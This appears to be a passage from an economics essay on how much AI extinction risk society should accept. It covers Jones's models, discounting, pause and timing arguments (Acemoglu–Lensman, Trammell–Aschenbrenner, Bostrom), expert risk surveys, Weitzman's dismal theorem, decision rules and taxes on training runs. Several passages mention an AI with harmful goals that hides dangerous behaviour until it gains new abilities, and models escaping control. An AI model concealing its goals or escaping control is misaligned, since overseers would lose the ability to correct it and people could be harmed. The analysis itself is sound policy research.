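In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Each future year counts 2% less than the one before, partly because people may not live to see it.

With a gamma of 2, if everyone could live at the ceiling of 7 from now on, the future would be worth 7/0.02, or 350 years of today's consumption. People start below the ceiling, and the shortfall shrinks as they get richer. Without AI, growth is 2% and the shortfall is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, so the future is worth 325. With AI, growth is 10% and the shortfall is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, so the future is worth 342. Society should accept a risk of extinction of up to 1 – 325/342, or 4.9%.

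The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each of Jones's cases. The first column uses a gamma of 1.01, which makes utility almost logarithmic.

| What AI brings | Gamma of about 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

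Infinite consumption barely raises the limit when gamma is 2 or 3, because it only removes the small shortfall that 10% growth would leave. With a gamma of 1 or less, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that most economists assume a gamma above 1.

Longer lives would justify a much larger risk of extinction than faster growth would. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a gamma of 2, this would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI did not raise growth at all. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how long people live. Extra years of life are not subject to the ceiling on utility that limits the value of extra consumption.

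The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends more on medicine than on wealth, and on whether the medical advances require the dangerous AI. If a narrower and safer system could halve the death rate, that gain would no longer count in favour of the dangerous one, and the acceptable risk would fall back to a few per cent.

### Discounting and people not yet born

At a discount rate of 7% a year, $100 received a century from now is worth 12 cents today. At 3% it is worth $5.20, and at 2% it is worth $13.80. The White House budget office sets the rates for US agencies in guidance called Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to use both 3% and 7%. A revision in November 2023 lowered the main rate to 2%, but the Trump administration restored the 2003 version in 2025. Compared with a 2% rate, a 3% rate cuts the weight of a loss a century away by 62%, and a 7% rate cuts it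 by 99%.

Official rates can reflect two different reasons for discounting: future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them, and people simply prefer to have good things sooner. In Jones's model, gamma already accounts for the first reason. Putting an official rate into his formula could therefore count the effect of growth twice. His own discount rate is:

impatience + death rate – birth rate

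Births lower the rate because Jones takes the total view, on which future people count too. On a person-affecting view, the formula leaves out births, and a future year matters only to the extent that people now alive will live to see it. Both views can produce his baseline rate of 2%. Without births, for example, impatience of 1% and a death rate of 1% add up to 2%.

The acceptable risk of extinction is lower if society cares more about the future. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, cutting the discount rate from 2% to 0.55% lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with a gamma of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a gamma of 3. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility, so AI only makes them rich sooner, while extinction would destroy a future that might never end.

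If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk to about 91%. Suppose people have no impatience and there are 4.5 births a year for every 1,000 people. The population shrinks by 0.55% a year if there are ten deaths per 1,000, but by only 0.05% if there are five. The total number of years that people would ever live is 11 times as large in the second case. A planner who wants the largest total would therefore accept any risk up to 1 – 1/11, or 91%.

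Most of that gain comes from the extra people born because the population lasts longer. On a person-affecting view with no impatience, each living person would risk 100 years of life for a chance at 200, which justifies an extinction risk of about 50%. Jones gets the same 50% on the total view if the number of births each year is fixed, because doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population.

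The essay *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* tests how much the result depends on valuing a larger population. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk of extinction is 52% when each additional person counts equally. It falls to 36% or 8% under two formulas in which additional people count for less as the population grows. Caring about the future therefore doesn't settle how much risk to take. A planner who wants as many years of life as possible might accept a risk that one who mainly wants humanity to survive would reject.

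### Waiting to learn

Jones's planner learns nothing by waiting, and the AI never becomes safer. Houlden considers an AI that would raise growth to 30% and adds a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause does more harm than good because it delays the growth. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either society has a low discount rate or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The gain can reach 3.3% of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4%. Houlden later found an error in his calculations for longer pauses, and in the corrected code some of those pauses are worthwhile.

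A pause can also give people time to learn whether the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a planner who introduces AI one sector at a time. They assume a 20% chance that the technology will turn out to have disastrous uses, which would come to light after 20 years on average. The harm in each sector using it would then be between one and five times the sector's output, and half of those sectors would be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools that cannot stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

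Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous, from 20% at the start to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The planner therefore adopts it first in the sectors where the harm would be smallest. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

To show why it can make sense to adopt a better technology more slowly, the next table applies their formula in year 40 to a sector where the harm would be three times the new technology's output. All amounts are relative to the sector's annual output with the old technology.

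| | Technology improves by 2.6% a year | Technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output this year from switching | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| Loss if disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back | 232 | 2,104 |
| Chance of that this year | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Expected loss | 0.19 | 1.72 |
| Best choice | Switch | Wait |

The harm grows with the technology's power, by 3.8% a year in the right-hand column. The planner discounts it by only 4% a year, so harm far in the future counts almost as much as immediate harm. If the harm were smaller than the output, faster improvement would instead be a reason to adopt sooner. Private firms adopt too early in either case because they bear only part of the harm.

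This argument for waiting works best for disasters that people survive. After a disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, half the affected sectors return to the old technology, whereas extinction would leave nobody to switch back. They also assume that people discover the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can discover it only through use, they learn very little during a complete pause. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* therefore recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them.

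Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are less hopeful about learning from experience. They assume that people could not reverse a takeover by advanced AI, so the first attempt to give it safe goals has to succeed. An AI with harmful goals might also do nothing dangerous until it gained some new ability. Forty years without a disaster would then be weak evidence of safety, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model they reduce the estimated danger by more than four-fifths.

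If nobody can remove the risk of extinction entirely, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model may prefer never to build an AI, even one that could make the economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. Like Jones, they find that the answer changes if the benefit of consumption has no ceiling, though the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

### Hurrying through a dangerous period

In Jones's model, humanity faces no risk of extinction while the AI is off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether stagnation is safe. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist, and a world that stopped developing would remain exposed to them indefinitely.

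Suppose today's technology carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and better technology would eventually remove it. If that takes 50 years, the chance of extinction before then is 39%. If progress is twice as fast, so that it takes 25 years, the chance falls to 22%. If progress stops, extinction is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this kind of risk "state risk", because it depends on the state of technology at the time.

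"Transition risk" comes from developing something new. The effect of speed on this risk depends on how much more dangerous faster development is. The table shows what happens if society makes the same technological progress in half the time. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the annual risks over time.

| Effect of doubled speed on the annual risk | Effect on cumulative hazard |
|---|---|
| No change | Halves |
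| Doubles | No change |
| Quadruples | Doubles |

The first row is pure state risk. Jones's models belong in the second row, where each step forward carries the same risk at any speed, and only stopping reduces the danger. Developers who skip safety tests to win a race might fit the third row.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that as people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they may give up a larger share of their consumption to reduce risk. The annual risk can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern the authors call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their simulation, gamma is 1.5 and the annual risk today is 0.1%. The risk rises for about 25 more years before falling, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

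This result requires bounded utility, which means a gamma above 1. If gamma is 1 or less, extra consumption remains so attractive that people never cut the risk fast enough, and a catastrophe eventually happens. A gamma above 1 both makes Jones's planner reluctant to accept risk for growth and allows growth to make the world safer.

The argument for speed assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger and that safety technology advances along with other technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast other technology advances. Humanity then has a chance of surviving if other technology advances slowly, but none if it advances quickly enough. Speeding up AI could have this effect if research on controlling it did not keep pace. They also stress that their argument is no reason to oppose regulating dangerous technologies,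 since faster growth helps partly by leading people to regulate them strictly sooner.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, so a society has to choose between growth and survival only above it.

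### Waiting while people die

Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the harm from delay by the danger to civilisation, whereas Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures it by the deaths of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

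Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the risk fast enough. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay cuts it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, a loss that also comes to 2 points, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year's delay cuts it by 5 points and the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, so it is worth waiting 9.4 years, until the risk has fallen to about 19%. The table lists more of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

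| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Impatience favours caution here, because most of the extra years of life are far in the future. Discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit for an immediate launch from 97% to 44% if waiting brings no safety progress. It also lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, impatience can favour an earlier launch.

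Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Safety tests would make the pause more useful. In one of his scenarios, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. Tests help only if developers are willing to act on the results. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

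The best launch date also differs between people. Bostrom reasons that the old and the sick should favour an earlier launch, because they may not live to see a later one. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, disagrees. He calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

Adding up expected years of life can also justify killing most people for the benefit of a few. If a treatment killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would approve of forcing that treatment on everyone. An extinction risk is fairer in one respect, because everyone either lives or dies together, but the 97% limit comes from the same calculation. Bostrom also tries a formula in which extra years of life gradually lose value, which lengthens the best delays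 somewhat.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. In earlier work that counted them, he found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 10,000 years to its expected future, which is far longer than any delay now under discussion.

For a planner who takes that view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and that a successful launch would remove all other dangers. If those other dangers pose a 0.1% risk a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. If they pose a 1% risk a year, the planner should wait only about eight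 years, when the risk from AI is still almost 9%.

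## When the probabilities are unknown

Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and Bostrom considers initial risks from 5% to 80%. Nobody has measured any of these figures. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for chances that people can calculate from the rules of a game or from records of similar cases. When nobody can calculate the odds, economists call it Knightian uncertainty.

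The difference affects how people choose. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player wins a prize for drawing red. Many people prefer the urn with the known mix, and they still prefer it when the prize is for black. No single probability explains both choices, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance in the urn with the unknown mix.

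Leigh notes in the Australian Treasury lecture that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, so insurers can set premiums and cities can decide how many firefighters to hire. There is no such record for AI catastrophe. We can infer little from the few years since chatbots came into wide use, because even with a 50% annual chance of disaster, there would be a one in 16 chance of four years passing without one. Developers also keep changing the technology, so the safety of one system is weak evidence about the next. Leigh adds that some of the gravest dangers may be ones nobody has imagined yet.

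### What experts say instead

Economists use expert opinion in place of a historical record. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They offered payment and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 15% (2,778 people) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives their answers to three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each researcher saw one version, chosen at random.

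| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The researchers' median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice their median for extinction from AI advances overall, even though the first is included in the second and so can't be more likely. The means exceed the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

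Researchers who fear AI may have been more likely to respond, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median was also 5% among those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. It also acknowledges that the word "disempowerment" makes it unclear how many respondents had actual extinction in mind.

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, tend to give lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for specialists. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates, and suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. In *Results from an adversarial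 collaboration on AI risk*, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among 11 participants recruited because they were worried about AI, and 0.12% among 11 sceptics. If a life is valued at $10 million, those figures imply an expected loss per person of $2 million and $12,000 respectively.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer figures from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey question was about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

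| Speed of AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers from the median expert suggest that much of the disagreement about danger may be about how fast AI will improve, which people can check much sooner.

Some researchers at the AI companies are more pessimistic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation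 or coordinated slowdown. An analyst can't average these estimates, because they differ in time frame and conditions.

### How far the answers move

Small changes in a question can change the answer by orders of magnitude. In a survey of college graduates that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. AI Impacts doubts that the effect would be as large among researchers used to working with numbers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

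Estimates also depend on who is asked. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people attending Soares's talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used the first of the AI Impacts wordings but asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. The ten who called themselves experts either kept their answers or lowered them.

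In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models. Nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle nine-tenths of the human researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement adds little evidence. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published polls and other human writing in their training data.

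### Whether governments should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue against basing policy on these estimates. A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past cases, from a well-tested theory or from personal judgement. AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Success at predicting elections doesn't show that a forecaster can judge very small chances. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of the events happens, that does little to show which forecaster is more accurate, because there would be a 37% chance of that result even if each event had a 1% chance.

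Others object to how the numbers affect the public. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics worry speculation about the future distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) argues that the event itself is too vague. Risk analysts multiply the chance of a hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. In many AI scenarios the immediate hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear war, and virologists and military experts know more about those than AI researchers do. Benthall concludes that anyone who fears such a virus should spend more on public health, whether a person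 or an AI might design it. Splitting up the danger also gives economists something to measure, because there are records of past pandemics. It helps less with an AI takeover, because the missing evidence is about the AI itself.

AI Impacts replies to the critics that policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that a large group's stated guesses are often better than an official's unstated ones. Suppose a measure that costs Americans $34 billion would remove the whole risk of an AI catastrophe that kills them all. If each life is valued at $10 million, a government that rejects the measure as poor value is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 100,000.

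Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good across the whole range of risk estimates. Better defences against computer break-ins might qualify, because they would be useful even if AI never threatened humanity. Policymakers can choose such policies without knowing the probability of catastrophe. But this approach can't settle whether to delay a valuable AI system for five years, because the delay is a good idea at some probabilities and a bad one at others.

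### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a shortage of data can by itself make the worst outcomes dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose economic growth varies from year to year along a bell curve. An analyst who knows the average and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, puts the chance of a year five standard deviations below average at 1 in 3.5 million. An analyst who has to estimate both from four years of data, with no other information, must allow for the possibility that the true spread is much wider than it looks. She puts the chance of a year five estimated standard deviations below her estimated average at about 1 in 100. Ten years of data would lower it to about 1 in 2,000, but with any finite amount of data, her probability distribution for future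 growth still has a fat tail.

Weitzman combined this with the ordinary assumption that money matters more to poorer people. With a gamma of 2, a dollar matters 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level. As consumption approaches zero, the harm grows without limit. If the harm grows fast enough to offset the shrinking chance of ever worse outcomes, the expected loss is infinite. This result, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, implies that people today should be willing to give up almost anything to make future consumption a little more secure.

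A simple list of disasters has the same effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on without end. The chance of any disaster at all is only 1.1%. With a gamma of 2, a year at a tenth of today's consumption is a loss equivalent to 9 years' consumption at today's value. At a hundredth the loss is 99 years' worth, and at a thousandth it is 999. The expected loss is therefore:

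1% × 9 + 0.1% × 99 + 0.01% × 999 + …

Each term adds about 0.1, so the sum grows without limit. A person would give up any share of her consumption below 100% to escape a 1.1% risk.

Now put a limit on how bad any outcome can be. The next table measures losses in years of today's consumption.

| Largest possible loss | Expected loss | Share of consumption a person would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.07 | 6.3% |
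| 100 | 0.20 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 23.1% |
| 1 million | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| No limit | Infinite | Almost everything |

The answer is now finite, but it depends on the limit. The first row uses Jones's value for a year of life, about six years' consumption, and assumes that nothing is worse than death. If extinction also destroys the value of future lives, the limit is higher, so people who disagree about how to count those not yet born will disagree about which row to use.

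William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat and the loss grows without limit as consumption nears zero. People accept small risks of death for modest gains, as when they drive to a restaurant, so they don't behave as if they faced an unlimited loss. By the same reasoning, a society would also have to spend almost without limit to guard against asteroids and every other remote threat, which it could not afford to do all at once.

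In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck capped the value of an extra dollar to the very poor. With that cap, a thin-tailed belief can justify at least as much spending as a fat-tailed one, because moderately bad outcomes account for much of the expected loss. Estimating the value of AI safety would therefore require studying disasters that kill millions as well as those that kill everyone.

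Antony Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) is more favorable to Weitzman. Millner found that disputing the fat tail did not remove the problem, since economists could extend the theorem to meet critics' objections. He accepted the objection to unlimited losses, but pointed out that economists must then decide how bad a catastrophe is, and their usual formulas work poorly when a catastrophe changes the size of the population. Weitzman himself had suggested limiting losses based on something like the value of a statistical life, and warned that the results would be very sensitive to the limit chosen.

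Leigh notes that Jones's case for heavy spending on AI safety reaches a conclusion similar to the theorem's but does not rely on the theorem, since Jones values extinction at a finite sum.

### Several catastrophes at once

Threats other than AI could also cause a catastrophe. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey estimates that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a 15% chance this century of a catastrophe from any cause that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. Martin and Pindyck's work on averting catastrophes shows why governments can't always evaluate such threats separately.

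Suppose people would give up 20% of their consumption to remove the threat of an economic disaster caused by AI if the threat of a pandemic remained, and 20% to remove the pandemic threat if the AI threat remained. Removing either threat costs 18% of consumption, so each project passes its own cost-benefit test. In Martin and Pindyck's model with a gamma of 2, however, carrying out one project is as good as a 2.5% rise in consumption, while carrying out both is only as good as a 0.9% rise. After the first threat is gone, removing the second is worth 16.7% of remaining consumption, which is less than its cost. The second project is worth less because a disaster hurts less when no other disaster is likely to have made people poor already.

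The government should therefore choose only one project, even though each looked worthwhile on its own. If each cost only 1% of consumption, it should do both, and judging them separately would lead to the same decision.

Threats of extinction can interact in the opposite way. If humanity faces two independent threats, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone, it has a 25% chance of surviving both. Removing one threat raises that chance by 25 percentage points, to 50%. Removing the other as well raises it by another 50 points, to 100%. So work on AI safety is worth more if other people are dealing with nuclear weapons and pathogens, because a world that survives AI is then more likely to survive those threats too.

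### Other rules for deciding

Some economists and philosophers propose rules for choosing without settling on one probability. We can compare these rules using the release worth $455 billion to the developer and the public together. Suppose a year of further tests would reduce its value to $400 billion and cut the risk by 90%. Officials' best guess is that an immediate release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all Americans, but some experts they trust say 1 in 1,000. The table gives the net benefit in billions of dollars, counting each life at $10 million.

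| | Best guess (1 in 100,000) | Highest estimate (1 in 1,000) | Worst possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +421 | –2,945 | All Americans die |
| Test for a year, then release | +397 | +60 | All Americans die |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | Nothing gained |

The expected loss depends on the average of all the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. A cost-benefit analysis that uses only the best guess favours immediate release. If officials give the higher estimate even a 1% chance of being right, the average risk roughly doubles, to 1 in 50,000, and testing becomes the better choice. An analyst who uses the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey and ignores the 16.2% mean may be making the same mistake as one who uses only the best guess.

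The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, regardless of probabilities. Here that means cancelling the release, even if the risk were one in a trillion. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends maximin only when people can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. Maximin also helps only if at least one option is safe. If the cancelled system might have stopped a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, all three options have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no basis for choosing among them.

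The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less drastic rule in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities, works out the expected result of each option under every one of them, and picks the option whose lowest expected result is highest. This rule can explain the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns, since a player who judges each bet by its worst possible mix will avoid the unknown urn both times. For the AI release, the rule favours testing, whose lowest expected result is +60. But the choice depends on which probabilities are in the set. If officials included an estimate above 1 in 850, the rule would favour cancelling the release, so a single very worried expert could determine the decision.

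Engineers often use safety margins, such as building a bridge to carry several times its expected load. The equivalent for an AI release is a ceiling on risk that leaves room for error. Applied to the highest risk estimate, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would barely allow release after testing, and a ceiling of 1 in a million would forbid it. Inspectors may find a ceiling easier to enforce than a full calculation, but it doesn't account for benefits, so the same limit would apply whether the benefit was a cure for cancer or a better video game.

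Leigh argues for keeping cost-benefit analysis, because without it governments would lose a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. In the example, immediate release is best if the average risk is below about 1 in 56,000, testing is best if it is between that and 1 in 850, and cancelling is best if it is higher. Officials who could agree that the risk falls in the wide middle range could choose testing without agreeing on a more exact number.

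Leigh also thinks uncertainty is a reason for more precaution when a mistake would be final, because nobody could learn from it and try again. The calculation supports this when the best guess is very low. If the best guess is 1 in 100,000, the true risk can be lower by at most 1 in 100,000 but higher by much more, so allowing for error raises the average. If the best guess were 50%, errors in the two directions could cancel out.

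### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be a better guide than surveys. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, look for their beliefs in the bond market. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is:

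interest rate = impatience + annual chance of extinction + gamma × growth rate

With impatience of 1%, a gamma of 1 and growth of 1.5%, the interest rate is 2.5%. If investors expected growth of 10%, the rate would be 11%. Chow and colleagues find that long-term rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. In a 2023 essay, they concluded from the low rates at the time that investors did not expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction within 30 years.

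During 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year. That yield is hard to reconcile with a general belief in explosive growth, but it is weaker evidence about extinction. Hubinger's 10% over a decade amounts to about 1% a year, so even if every investor agreed with him, the rate in the example would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. Nobody knows people's impatience or gamma well enough to detect such a small difference. Williams's 70% within three years would be much easier to detect, because it would push three-year rates above 30%.

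Other forces also move interest rates by a point or more. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will grow from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, and demand for savings on that scale can raise rates whatever investors believe about extinction. Fear of a disaster that people would survive lowers rates, because someone who expects to lose her job or half her income saves more. This could hide the effect of a fear of extinction.

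Investors who foresee extinction also have no good way to profit from it. If one of them borrows $100,000 for 30 years at 2.5%, she will owe about $210,000. If she is right, she never has to repay the debt, but she gains only what she enjoyed spending before extinction. If she is wrong, she may be ruined. Few lenders would offer her such a loan without security. By contrast, an investor who foresees a company's bankruptcy can bet against its shares and survive to collect the profit. According to the Clark Center article, investors' main worries about AI in September 2026 were overvalued shares, the concentration of the market in a few firms and complicated financing. An investor can survive those dangers and make money from predicting them.

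## Taxes, liability and insurance for harms too large to pay for

Investors have no good way to profit from foreseeing extinction, so market prices are unlikely to make AI firms face its cost. A government can tax firms in advance for the risk they create, let victims sue afterwards, or require firms to buy insurance. These policies work for factory smoke and car crashes, where the harm is measurable and the injurer can usually pay for it.

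### A tax on a training run

A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model. Suppose one run adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $3.4 billion, so the Pigouvian tax is the same amount. The developer goes ahead only if the model will earn more than that. At a risk of one in 10,000, the tax is $340 billion. Few firms could hope to earn that much from a single model, so the tax would effectively ban the run. Counting everyone alive would raise the two taxes to $80 billion and $8 trillion.

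The tax scales with the estimated probability of harm, so any uncertainty about the probability carries over to the tax. When worried and sceptical forecasters debated AI risk, the worried group's median estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. If two officials disagreed by that factor about the same run, and the sceptic proposed a tax of $3.4 billion, the other would propose about $570 billion.

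Mistakes in either direction are expensive. Suppose a run would earn its developer $100 billion and benefit nobody else. If the true risk is one in a million but the government charges $340 billion, the developer cancels the run and society misses out on an expected net gain of $96.6 billion. If the true risk is one in 10,000 but the government charges $3.4 billion, the developer goes ahead and society takes an expected net loss of $240 billion. Neither mistake is likely to end in a catastrophe, so the government would probably never find out it had made one.

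Still, a tax has an advantage over a lawsuit, because the developer pays while it is solvent and the government exists. The money could also pay for oversight. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Congress provided up to $10 million in the 2026 budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. A single tax of $3.4 billion would fund the center at that level for 340 years. A tax may also be easier to enact than other rules, since the US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority.

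### What to tax

Nobody can measure danger directly, so the tax has to fall on something else. The table shows how some possible tax bases fail to track the risk of catastrophe.

| What the government taxes | How the tax can miss the danger |
|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | It charges the same for a weather model as for an equally large model that can design viruses |
| Sales of AI services | It charges nothing for a dangerous model that a lab uses only for its own research |
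| Profits above a normal return | It charges the same whether the profits come from safe or dangerous products |
| Release of a new model | It charges nothing for a model that escapes control before release |

Computing power is at least measurable. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a tax of $3.4 billion comes to $34 for every 10<sup>18</sup> operations. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed to reach a given ability halved every year, the tax on a model with that ability would fall to an eighth in three years, though the model would be just as dangerous. A tax that applies only to runs above a certain size also gives developers a reason to stay just below that size. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen) calls such thresholds brittle for this reason.

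They find that a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, falls mainly on the use of models and misses most of the work of creating them. A tax on bought computing power covers training as well, but large firms can avoid it by building their own data centres. A tax on the electricity that data centres use reaches those firms too, but it also falls on much activity that has nothing to do with AI.

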